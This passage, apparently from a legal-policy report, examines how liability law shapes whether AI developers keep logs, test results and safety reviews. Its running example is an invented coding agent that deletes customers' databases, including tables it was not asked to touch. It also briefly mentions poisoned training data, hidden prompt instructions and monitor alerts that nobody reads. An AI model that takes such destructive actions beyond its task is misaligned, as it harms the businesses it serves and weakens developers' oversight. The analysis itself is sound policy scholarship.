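For AI incidents, though, logs are a poor substitute for an analysis of them. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had a large computing budget, but they still had to use AI agents for much of the reading. An injured person with the same logs might never reach the conclusion the developer's engineers had already put in a report.

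A privilege triggered by incidents could also shield evidence that a developer had notice of a danger. A developer sells the same agent to many customers, so it can learn from one incident that another may follow. When the agent wiped Corvane's own database in April, such a privilege might have covered the reviewer's note and the engineer's suggestion. Lindmoor would then have lost its best proof that Corvane knew of the danger before May. Corvane could have reviewed the deletion candidly, done nothing, and withheld the review from the next victim.

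A narrower privilege would protect a review only in lawsuits over the incident it examined. Corvane could withhold the June report from Lindmoor, but not from a business whose database the agent wiped in September. Developers could investigate an incident without the review being used against them in lawsuits over it, but if they ignored the findings, the review could become evidence after a later incident. Some lawyers would still advise against writing a report if they expected the problem to recur, so the privilege would work best alongside a duty to investigate serious incidents.

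Even this version would deprive Lindmoor of some evidence, since it learned of the April alert from the second page of the June report. To make up for that, the law could require Corvane to give Lindmoor a list of similar earlier incidents, with the original alerts and logs. Lindmoor would then have the evidence of what Corvane knew, but not the engineers' later opinions about what they should have done.

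## Laws that require records or penalise missing ones

The quality of a list of earlier incidents depends on the records behind it, and the federal rules of procedure and evidence don't require Corvane to make any. Other laws require records or penalise a company for not having them. They do this in four ways. A duty to record requires a company to make or keep certain records. A presumption lets a court treat a fact as proven because a record is missing, unless the company disproves it. Some defences are available only to a company whose files support them. And a duty to report requires a company to tell a regulator about its tests or accidents, which it can hardly do without records.

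### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct duty to record. It requires "high-risk" systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lives. These systems include software that screens job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people to identify when the system may become dangerous or change substantially, to monitor it after its release, and to supervise its operation. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

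The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must keep the logs for at least six months. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, this duty covers only logs the provider controls, and data-protection law may set a different period. Businesses that use the system have the same duty for logs they control.

A provider must keep its technical documentation and quality-management paperwork for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. The technical documentation includes dated and signed test reports, so providers must keep test results as well as design descriptions.

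None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Corvane's coding agent probably isn't high-risk, so even if these duties had been in force, the Act would not have required a log of what happened on 19 May.

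A different part of the Act, Article 55, does apply to the largest AI developers, and has done so since August 2025. It requires a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to track and document serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The required records cover red-team results and incident investigations, but the article doesn't specify how detailed they must be.

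Except for biometric identification, the logging rules also leave the details to the company. AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, tells providers to review their measures for dealing with each risk and decide which need a record. A draft European standard takes a similar approach, according to VDE, a German engineering association. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish that standard, *prEN 18229-1*, on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

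This flexibility is reasonable, because it would be hard to write one list of events for both recruitment software and insulin pumps. But a provider that has overlooked a danger won't log the events that would reveal it, and a provider can also log very little on purpose. For a system that delivers insulin, AESIA suggests recording the time and size of each dose, blood glucose before and after it, and any alerts. A maker might argue that doses and error codes are enough. With only those records, someone investigating an overdose would know how much insulin the patient received, but not whether the sensor had misread the glucose level or the model had chosen the wrong dose for a correct reading.

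The problem is worse for AI agents because more things can go wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial adviser's AI agent that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Someone may have poisoned its training data, corrupted the documents it consults, or hidden instructions in its input, or the model's developer may simply have updated it. A log of what the agent told clients would be consistent with any of these causes.

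The company with the logging duty may not have the information either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a hiring system built on another company's general-purpose model. The builder is responsible for complying with the high-risk rules, but the model's developer may hold the technical details the builder needs. If the developer also keeps the reasoning traces, they aren't under the builder's control, so the six-month duty doesn't cover them. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and access the builder gets, and the 2026 amendments let authorities fine companies that breach this requirement.

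So the logging duty mostly covers interaction and action logs. It covers reasoning traces and monitor alerts only if the provider treats them as relevant events. It would not have required Corvane to keep the engineer's chat message.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on reporting than on record-keeping. It applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable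 schedule.

The law's main retention rule is narrow. Glassman explains in *California's SB 53* that a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must explain the redactions and keep the redacted content for at least five years. This preserves the full version of a published document, but not the test runs, alerts or arguments behind it.

New York's RAISE Act originally required much more. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to keep detailed test results, and to keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was in use plus five years (Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026)). The legislature then amended the act under a deal with the governor. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the text with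 California's but kept several original provisions. The duty to keep detailed test results probably didn't survive, since California has no equivalent. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

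If the duty to keep test results has gone, that is a real loss. Corvane's February tests were useful because someone recorded that the agent had deleted unrelated tables in 3 of 200 runs. Someone summarising the tests might write only that they found "occasional unintended actions". SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that summary would be vague rather than false. The law also covers only very large-scale dangers, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Even the deletion of all Corvane's customer records could fall far below that threshold.

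A developer can also make its duties easier by publishing a vague framework. Almost any testing would satisfy a commitment to "appropriate testing", whereas a commitment to 200 test runs before each release would require the developer to carry out all 200.

None of these AI laws requires a company to keep its internal messages, but American law does require securities firms to keep their business communications. Regulators have imposed more than $2 billion in penalties since 2021 because staff used unapproved channels, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The regulators don't have to show that a missing message concealed anything. A similar rule for AI developers would preserve a great deal of evidence about safety decisions, but it would also give engineers another reason to talk by phone instead of writing.

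### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to evidence and penalises companies that withhold it. It applies to products, including software and AI, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The EU corrected the original text, which said "after" 9 December (Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules (Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)), and AI developers change their products often.

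The patient who received the insulin overdose could use the directive, but Lindmoor couldn't, because only individuals can claim and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. Under Article 9, the patient first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets.

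This is a big change in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's files. It goes further than Rule 34 in the United States in one respect, because a court can order a company to present its evidence in an easily understandable way, which may mean compiling or classifying material. A maker couldn't satisfy such an order by sending the patient ten million lines of raw logs. Reed Smith also warns that many EU countries don't recognise privilege for communications with in-house lawyers. A developer might therefore have to disclose advice in Europe that it could withhold in the United States.

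Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the injured person but provides several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as Article 9 required. | The product was defective. |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against this kind of damage. | The product was defective. |
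| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use, and this caused the damage. | The product was defective. |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect. | The defect caused the damage. |
| Even after disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely. | A defect, a causal link, or both |

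A missing log doesn't automatically trigger any of these rules. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a maker that never logged glucose readings hasn't failed to disclose them. But according to the directive's preamble, the rule about mandatory safety requirements covers a product that lacks the means to log its operation where the law requires them. Without that passage, a maker could argue that the rule doesn't apply because a log doesn't protect anyone from an overdose. From August 2028, an insulin system with no logging function would break Article 12 of the AI Act and so, in a lawsuit, count as defective until its maker proved otherwise.

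That gives the maker a strong incentive to install a logging function but little incentive to make it record anything useful. The preamble refers to a product that isn't equipped to log, so the thin log of doses and error codes would probably pass. Poor logs could still hurt the maker. The patient could cite them to argue that proof was excessively difficult, and would then have to show only that a defect was likely. The maker would also need good records to rebut the presumption.

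Article 9 could reach all six kinds of record, including the internal discussion, if they are relevant. How well it works will depend on national law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into their laws about four months before the deadline. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Member states generally can't make the rules stricter or looser, but Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to show excessive difficulty. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but the courts would have to interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as its wording allows.

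### When the missing record counts as proof

Under section 630h(3) of the German Civil Code, if a doctor was required to record an important medical measure and its result in the patient's file and did not, the court presumes that the doctor never took the measure. The same applies if the doctor fails to keep the file for the required period, normally ten years after treatment. The doctor can rebut the presumption, for instance with testimony from a nurse who was in the room.

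This rule could apply to companies that American spoliation law doesn't cover, such as Dunmore, the invented developer whose engineers discussed dangers only by phone. Suppose that a law required developers to record certain safety tests and copied section 630h(3). If Dunmore claimed that it had tested its agent for deletions but had no record of the test, the court would presume that it hadn't run the test. The presumption is fairly modest, because the plaintiff would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the loss.

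The obvious way around such a rule is to fill in the form without doing the work. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with one version of this problem in 2021, when it held that an entry in an electronic patient file doesn't indicate that the treatment took place if the software lets someone change entries without leaving a trace. An AI developer whose agents can alter their own logs can expect the same objection.

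*Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987) allowed a stronger presumption. A woman had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy after being sterilised at a Florida hospital, and the hospital couldn't produce the surgeon's report of the operation. The state's Supreme Court held that if the missing report hindered her ability to prove her case, the hospital would have to prove that the surgeon had not been negligent. She didn't have to show that anyone had lost the report on purpose. The court rejected a lower court's proposal to make the presumption impossible to rebut in some cases. That proposal would have made a careful surgeon liable for someone else's record-keeping.

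In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a federal appeals court held that breaking a record-retention rule can justify an adverse inference even if nobody expected a lawsuit, as long as the rule was meant to protect people like the plaintiff. Robert Byrnie had sued for discrimination after a Connecticut school rejected him for a full-time job as an art teacher. The school had destroyed notes and ballots from the selection process, although a federal regulation required it to keep them for two years.

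*Byrnie* could have been very useful to people suing AI developers, because it would turn any legal duty to keep logs into a duty owed to future plaintiffs. Rule 37(e) has since made it much weaker for electronic records, because the rule requires intent and because, as its drafters noted, an independent duty to keep data isn't necessarily a duty to preserve it for litigation. The regulation in *Byrnie* also required the school to keep the records it made but not to make any, so a selection committee that took no notes would not have violated it.

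### A defence for companies with the right files

Texas instead gives companies an incentive to keep records. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the act's safe harbour gives a defence to companies that can document their adherence to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

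The statute requires somewhat more than that. One version of the defence covers a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. Another covers a company that discovers the violation through testing, including red-teaming. The defence therefore rewards companies for looking for problems, and they mainly need records of their tests and internal reviews to use it. The second version could help a developer that is afraid to red-team its models because of what it might find.

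However, only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, so the safe harbour gives no protection against a private lawsuit like Lindmoor's. In a negligence suit, following a recognised standard is evidence of reasonable care but isn't conclusive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that NIST's framework already has legal weight for this reason, and that thorough documentation can reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that evidence of good governance can reduce a company's exposure to liability and make it easier to insure.

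As a warning about paperwork, the same paper describes how Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and how serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures. Corvane could similarly produce a binder that matches each part of the NIST framework to one of its policies without mentioning the 3 failures in 200 runs. Kierans and colleagues want the framework to require companies to document their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them. That would make the binder far more informative, but it would also require companies to create the documents that plaintiffs most want to read, such as the product manager's reply about annoyed customers, which gave a reason for a risk trade-off.

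### What a board's minutes leave out

Company directors face a further penalty for missing records. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring serious risks and must respond to the warnings it produces. If they don't, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. Any damages normally go to the company, not to the people its products hurt.

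*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed a 2015 listeria outbreak in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream that killed three people. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes and found no regular discussion of food safety, no committee responsible for it, and no sign that managers had passed on reports of contamination. The company replied that it had followed food-safety regulations and that managers had told the board about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholder's suit proceed because the gaps in the minutes supported an inference that the directors had made no effort to monitor the company's most important risk.

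A Delaware judge applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. Before the second crash, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. Shareholders had obtained more than 630,000 pages of company records before filing their complaint, and the judge could infer that a safety discussion missing from those pages had never happened. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Both rulings came before any trial, so the courts decided only that the inference was reasonable. Shareholders still lose most such suits.

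This duty covers only the board's deliberations and any test results and incident reports that managers send it. Delaware narrowed the duty further in 2025 by amending the law that lets shareholders inspect company records. Shareholders can now usually get formal documents such as minutes and board presentations, but not emails. If the minutes don't exist, a court can order the company to produce something equivalent. A company therefore has more reason to keep formal minutes and to write them so that they reflect well on the company.

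An AI developer could satisfy much of this with a safety committee, a quarterly agenda item, and minutes recording that "the directors received an update on model safety and asked questions". If the directors made an honest attempt to have a monitoring system, courts rarely examine how good it is. But directors who learn of a specific danger and ignore it can be liable, which gives managers a reason to keep their updates general. Minutes that recorded the 3 failures in 200 runs, and the directors' reasons for releasing the agent anyway, would be much more useful to Corvane's engineers, but a shareholder's lawyer would also quote them first.

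## The argument that liability discourages recording

Directors who expect a shareholder's lawyer to quote their minutes may prefer vague minutes, and an engineer who expects to testify may prefer a phone call to an email. The claim that lawsuits make AI developers record less about safety in general depends on four premises:

1. Safety records raise the expected cost of a lawsuit.
2. A developer pays little or no penalty for not making them.
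3. A developer can do its work without them.
4. The people who decide what to record respond to these incentives.

### Testing the premises

Records have made some lawsuits much more expensive. Ford's crash tests helped justify punitive damages in *Grimshaw*, and participants in Viscusi's experiment set higher awards against a carmaker that had put a price on the risk. In *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, Olson (2026) expects internal warnings, test results and product decisions to shape verdicts against AI developers too. Meta's $42 billion in penalties includes a $17 billion settlement with states in August 2026 over its products' effects on teenagers' mental health. AI developers may be more exposed than Meta was. For years Meta could rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, but legal experts say it doesn't cover text that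 a company's own model generates.

But a company can also win a case with a record showing that it found a danger and fixed it. If the fix works, nobody gets hurt and nobody sues, so the famous cases make records look more dangerous than they are. But the person writing a record can't know whether it will later help or hurt the company. The Corvane engineer who suggested a confirmation step in April couldn't tell whether the product manager would approve it or postpone it until the autumn.

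American courts rarely punish a company for failing to make a record that no law required. TorrentSpy received no penalty for the years in which it kept no logs. A developer without records can still lose, because a jury may decide that it should have tested its product, and some laws presume facts against a company when a required record is missing. The developer also gives up evidence that it took care. But a plaintiff who has to prove what an unperformed test would have found has a much weaker case than one who can read the result to the jury.

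The third premise is true of some records and false of others. Google ran one of the world's largest businesses while its one-to-one chats disappeared after 24 hours by default. But Corvane's engineers need the log to work out why an agent deleted a database, and they need the February test results to tell whether the next version is any better. Someone defending the argument could reply that a developer can still do without the records that hurt it most in front of a jury, such as a written warning to a manager. I think this is right, but it makes the argument much narrower.

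The people in charge also seldom pay for a lawsuit themselves, which is a good reason to doubt that they respond to the threat of one. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay anything themselves. Penalties can also come late. Meta's $25 billion penalty concerned events that had become public nearly a decade earlier, and a manager who makes a decision today may have left long before a jury hears about it.

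However, a company's lawyers think about lawsuits whether or not its managers do, and they can influence what hundreds of employees write by changing a training course or a default setting. Insurance doesn't remove the incentive either, because insurers usually renew policies every year and may charge more after a bad claim. Some penalties also come faster. New Mexico sued Meta over child safety in 2023, and by August 2026 the company owed $942 million in that case (Gil, 2026, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*).

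### When recording pays

The premises can all be partly true, so what matters is how the effects add up. Let *p* be the chance that a product causes harm that leads to a lawsuit, *q* the chance that the developer loses the suit, *D* the damages, and *c* the cost of recording. The subscript 1 means that the developer keeps records and 0 means that it doesn't. Recording then pays when

p₁ × q₁ × D₁ + c < p₀ × q₀ × D₀

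Suppose a developer without records has a 2% chance of causing such harm in a year and a 30% chance of losing the resulting suit. Records help its engineers find problems, which cuts the chance of harm to 1.2%, but they also help plaintiffs, which raises the chance of losing to 50%. Damages are $100 million either way, and recording costs nothing. The expected cost is $0.6 million with records (1.2% × 50% × $100 million) and $0.6 million without them (2% × 30% × $100 million), so the developer has no financial reason to prefer either.

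Its customers should care a great deal, because if the harm is also $100 million, records reduce the expected harm from $2 million to $1.2 million. The table shows what the developer would choose if the law changed one number at a time.

| Change | Cost with records | Cost without records | Cheaper for the developer | Expected harm with records | Expected harm without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | Neither | $1.2 million | $2 million |
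| Punitive damages double D₁ to $200 million | $1.2 million | $0.6 million | No records | $1.2 million | $2 million |
| A presumption against companies without records raises q₀ to 60% | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | Records | $1.2 million | $2 million |
| A privilege for safety reviews cuts q₁ to 30% | $0.36 million | $0.6 million | Records | $1.2 million | $2 million |

Records prevent the same amount of harm in every row, but the developer keeps them in only some rows. When damages are equal and recording is free, its choice depends on whether records reduce the chance of harm by a larger factor than they raise the chance of losing a lawsuit. Here the two costs are equal because both factors are about 1.67: the chance of harm falls from 2% to 1.2%, and the chance of losing rises from 30% to 50%. A record that prevents more harm than this, or helps plaintiffs less, is worth making even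 for a developer that cares only about lawsuits.

These numbers are invented, and no developer knows the real ones. The formula also leaves out everything an accident costs a company apart from damages. If each accident also cost the developer $50 million in lost business, records would save it another $0.4 million a year, enough to make recording the better choice in the first row but not in the second. With punitive damages, the developer would have to lose more than $75 million of business per accident for recording to save it money overall.

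A long wait for the verdict reduces the present value of every term in the inequality except *c*, which the developer pays now. Slow courts therefore weaken the case for expensive records, such as a large testing programme, more than the case for cheap ones.

### What economic models add

If the developer always pays for the harm it causes, both values of *q* are 100%. In the example, it would then pay $1.2 million with records and $2 million without them, so the records would save it $800,000, which is exactly the harm they prevent. This is close to a result in Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). As Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise it, strict liability gives companies the right incentive both to learn about a danger and to guard against it.

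Shavell found that under negligence the answer varies with the details of the rule, such as whether a company's liability depends only on how careful it was or also on whether it tried to learn about the risk. A developer that knew nothing would have little to fear if a court asked only whether it had acted sensibly on what it knew, but ignorance is a much worse defence if the court also asks what the developer should have found out.

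In a second 1992 paper, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can even make companies investigate too much, because a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing. Suppose a developer would certainly be found negligent without records and certainly not with them. In the example, recording would then save it $2 million but prevent only $0.8 million of harm.

Insurance can change these results. Suppose insurance costs a company $1 million if tests show its product is safe, $5 million if they show it is dangerous, and $3 million if it hasn't tested. Testing replaces a known premium with a gamble between a lower and a higher one. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this classification risk and show that a cautious company may prefer not to know whether its product is dangerous, under either strict liability or negligence. In their earlier work, this result depended on whether the insurer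 could tell who had tested. If it couldn't, information was always worth having.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell asked whether forcing companies to reveal what they know makes them learn less. In their model, a company can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, it publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Customers are suspicious of a silent company, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never tested, so it loses less by staying silent than by publishing a bad result.

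In an invented example, a company that tests its product has an even chance of finding it safe and making a profit of $9 million, or finding it dangerous and making $1 million. If it doesn't test and customers know this, it makes $4 million.

- **Disclosure is mandatory.** Testing brings an average profit of $5 million, the midpoint of $9 million and $1 million. That is $1 million more than not testing, so the company will pay up to $1 million for a test.
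- **Disclosure is voluntary.** A silent company makes, say, $3 million, because customers suspect that it may be hiding a bad result. Testing now brings an average of $6 million, the midpoint of $9 million and $3 million, so the company will pay up to $3 million for a test.

Mandatory disclosure thus gives customers better information from each test, but companies run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The same holds under negligence, because in their model companies always take enough care to avoid liability. Under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, since customers know they will be compensated whatever the tests show. If customers can prevent accidents by using the product carefully, a strictly liable company has a reason to publish bad results, because warned customers have fewer accidents.

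Discovery resembles mandatory disclosure, so the model partly supports the view that discovery discourages testing. But a company has to reveal its records in discovery only if somebody sues, and then often under a protective order, so the effect on its sales is probably smaller. The models also leave out most of what makes records dangerous to a company, because both papers assume that courts judge its care correctly. A damaging email would not change the outcome if the judge already knew how careful the company was. Real juries have to work this out from the records, which is why *q* rises in the formula when a developer keeps them.

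Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, made a version of the argument that depends heavily on this problem of proof. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) argues that the law rewards chemical manufacturers for not studying the long-term effects of their products. People who fall ill have to prove that a particular chemical caused the illness, and they usually can't without research that the manufacturer is best placed to do. Wagner proposed that if a manufacturer hadn't carried out basic safety tests, courts should presume that its product caused the harm unless it could prove otherwise. This would raise *q*₀ in the formula.

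Wagner's argument fits Corvane poorly, because nobody needs a long-term study to see that the agent deleted Lindmoor's bookings. It fits much better when a chatbot may be making some of its users depressed. Those users could have become depressed for many other reasons, and the developer has the conversations a researcher would need to find the cause. If the developer never studies those conversations, plaintiffs may be unable to prove causation, which means *q*₀ in the formula is close to zero.

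### How one written warning can force caution

In *The 6D effect*, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, agrees that companies avoid writing about danger because a written warning makes them much more likely to be held liable, but he reaches a more hopeful conclusion. A single emailed warning can also make a company more careful, because the company then knows what a plaintiff's lawyer would find. Casper calls this the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers" and advises employees at companies doing risky things to insist on discussing dangers in writing. He thinks AI developers should have explicit policies of documenting every discussion of risk.

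Suppose an engineer has found a fix that would reduce the chance of harm from 2% to 1.2%. If nobody has written anything down, the developer has a 30% chance of losing a suit, and by the formula the fix saves it $0.24 million in expected damages. If the engineer has sent an email about the danger, the chance of losing without the fix rises to 50%. If the chance is still 50% with the fix, the fix saves $0.4 million. If the email also exposes the developer to double damages, the fix saves $0.8 million, which is the full value of the expected harm it prevents.

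Casper and the people who worry about liability are describing the same incentive at different times. The prospect of double damages gives the developer a reason to discourage the email before anyone writes it, and a reason to fix the problem once someone has. Which effect is larger depends on how much control the developer has over what gets written. A company can tell its staff to phone instead, but it can't easily stop a determined engineer from sending the email or a customer from complaining in writing.

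Casper's examples don't show that warnings make companies careful. The post cites *Grimshaw*, a settlement over the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, and *Hardwick v. 3M*, a suit over long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. By Casper's own account, the companies in the first two examples had received warnings and ignored them, so those examples show only that a warning can cost a company money after an accident. The post is wrong to cite *Hardwick*, because no court found 3M negligent in that case. In November 2023 a federal appeals court ordered it dismissed because the plaintiff, a firefighter, couldn't trace the chemicals in his blood to the companies he had sued. The case better illustrates Wagner's point about proof.

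Good examples of companies fixing a problem after reading an email would be hard to find, because those companies have no reason to tell anyone. Casper may well be right about many companies. But a warning can also make a company too careful. If an employee writes that a feature could conceivably hurt someone, the company's lawyers may want the feature removed even though it is useful and the danger is tiny, because they don't want to defend the decision to keep it.

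Casper relies less on brave employees in a later paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. There, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) rename the idea the 7D effect, with "Dangerous Deeds" in place of "Dangers", and argue that governments should make documentation compulsory. They say that without a requirement, developers have a perverse incentive to suppress documentation and may voluntarily publish only what makes them look good. Of the paper's 15 goals for regulation, nine would have developers document things such as their risk assessments, monitoring and shutdown procedures. To stop this from becoming a formality, two more would give regulators the full documents and the public redacted copies, and let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed, which included the EU, China and the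 United States, had given courts that power.

A legal requirement to keep records deals with the weakness in Casper's first argument, because a company can no longer avoid a damaging record by not making one. Comparing companies is especially useful, because a developer that reported no failures after 20 test runs would look careless beside one that reported 3 failures in 200.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that a government that could regulate testing perfectly should also force companies to disclose the results, since companies could no longer respond by testing less. But they think regulators know too little about what to require. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. A rule for AI agents could similarly require 200 runs on database tasks and miss failures on email tasks. Requiring an engineer to write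 down a worry is also much harder than requiring a test report.

### How companies behave in practice

Lawyers advise companies to be careful about what they write. Casper and colleagues quote a 2016 guide from the legal website FindLaw called *Safe Communication*, which warns that documents can "swing a judge or a jury". In its example, an engineer notices a possible liability in a design and emails a supervisor about it. The engineer means to help, but the email's wording may later hurt the company in a lawsuit.

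Such guides are good evidence that lawyers see a danger in safety emails, but weaker evidence of what engineers do, because employees ignore a lot of corporate advice. Some of the advice is harmless. An engineer who writes "the agent deleted unrelated tables in 3 of 200 runs" instead of "we are criminally negligent" leaves a more accurate record. The problem begins when people can't tell advice to write carefully from advice not to write, and decide it is safer to write nothing.

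The interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues come closer to showing real behaviour. They suggest that lawsuits discourage written reports after a data breach much more than they discourage security testing before one.

Evidence from social media is harder to interpret. Days after the March verdicts, CNBC published *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026). Vanian reports that Meta had hired social scientists over a decade earlier to study how its services affected people. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said that their findings seemed to contradict the company's public image. Vanian also reports that Meta clamped down on its research teams, and asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic, which have paid researchers to study their products' effects and publish the results, will now decide that doing so isn't in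 their interest.

The verdicts can't have caused Meta's clampdown, because it began a few years earlier, after former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal research in 2021. Meta may have feared lawsuits, but it may equally have feared more leaks and bad headlines, which would be a problem for a company even if nobody could sue it. Such motives can be strong. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, which Casper and colleagues attribute to public relations.

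TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that some technology companies have cut their safety research teams and given outside academics less access. Companies cut research for many reasons, including cost, so these cuts are weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits. Vanian does not identify an AI developer that cut its research because of the verdicts. The fear that liability will discourage recording is reasonable, but so far it is mostly a prediction.

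The best evidence against this argument comes from hospitals. Doctors and hospitals have complained for decades that malpractice suits stop people from being open about mistakes. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, examined this in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), using a national survey and 35 interviews with people responsible for managing risk and improving patient safety in hospitals. She found that hospitals had become more open about errors even though they still faced lawsuits. Many also studied the suits, which sometimes revealed mistakes that their staff had never reported.

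Schwartz's findings seriously challenge the view that liability always suppresses records, but they don't show that lawsuits and openness can exist together under every set of rules. The respondents were describing their own work, and a risk manager may consider a hospital more open than a nurse would. More importantly, many states protect hospitals' internal reviews from discovery, and hospitals also have to satisfy regulators and accreditors. Hospitals may therefore be closer to the last row of the table, where a privilege encourages recording, than to an AI developer with no such protection.

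### Which records the argument fits

The argument is weakest for interaction logs and action logs. These logs prevent a lot of harm, because engineers can't fix an agent without them. Either side can use them in court, so they don't always help the plaintiff. Privacy and storage costs are better reasons than liability for a developer to delete them. Reasoning traces are similar, although a trace can contain an embarrassing sentence that no employee chose to write, such as the agent's guess that Lindmoor's database was only a test copy.

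The argument is also fairly weak for test results, as long as the developer means to act on them. A developer that will release its model whatever the tests find gets no reduction in *p*, only a higher *q* and possibly a higher *D*. Similarly, a monitor with enough reviewers can stop an agent before it does serious damage, but one whose alerts nobody reads mostly gives the plaintiff a list of warnings that the company missed. The threat of liability should therefore discourage testing and monitoring more among careless developers, who probably need the results more, than among careful ones.

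Liability is much more likely to discourage research into slow, widespread harms, for the reason Wagner gave. If a developer finds that its chatbot makes some users more isolated, it has given plaintiffs evidence of causation that they could hardly have produced themselves. The developer also can reduce the harm only by changing something that other users may like.

The argument also applies to written accounts of an accident, because a report can't prevent harm that has already happened. Suppose that Lindmoor is suing Corvane for $5 million, and that the June report raises Corvane's chance of losing by 10 percentage points. The report then has an expected cost of $0.5 million. But if it also reduces the chance of another deletion from 10% to 4%, and another deletion would cost Corvane $10 million, it has an expected saving of $0.6 million. Corvane should write the report, since it comes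 out $0.1 million ahead on average. A lawyer whose job is to defend the Lindmoor case will see the $0.5 million but may never consider the $0.6 million, which could explain why breach lawyers discouraged reports while security testing continued.

The argument that liability discourages recording applies best to internal deliberation. Corvane could have decided against the confirmation step in a five-minute call, and its agent would have worked just as well the next day. Because the manager said no, the chat thread did not make the agent safer, but it is the clearest proof that Corvane knew of the danger. If Casper is right, the engineer should have emailed the suggestion to someone more senior, who would then have had to worry about how a refusal would look to a jury.

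## Effects on oversight and incident learning

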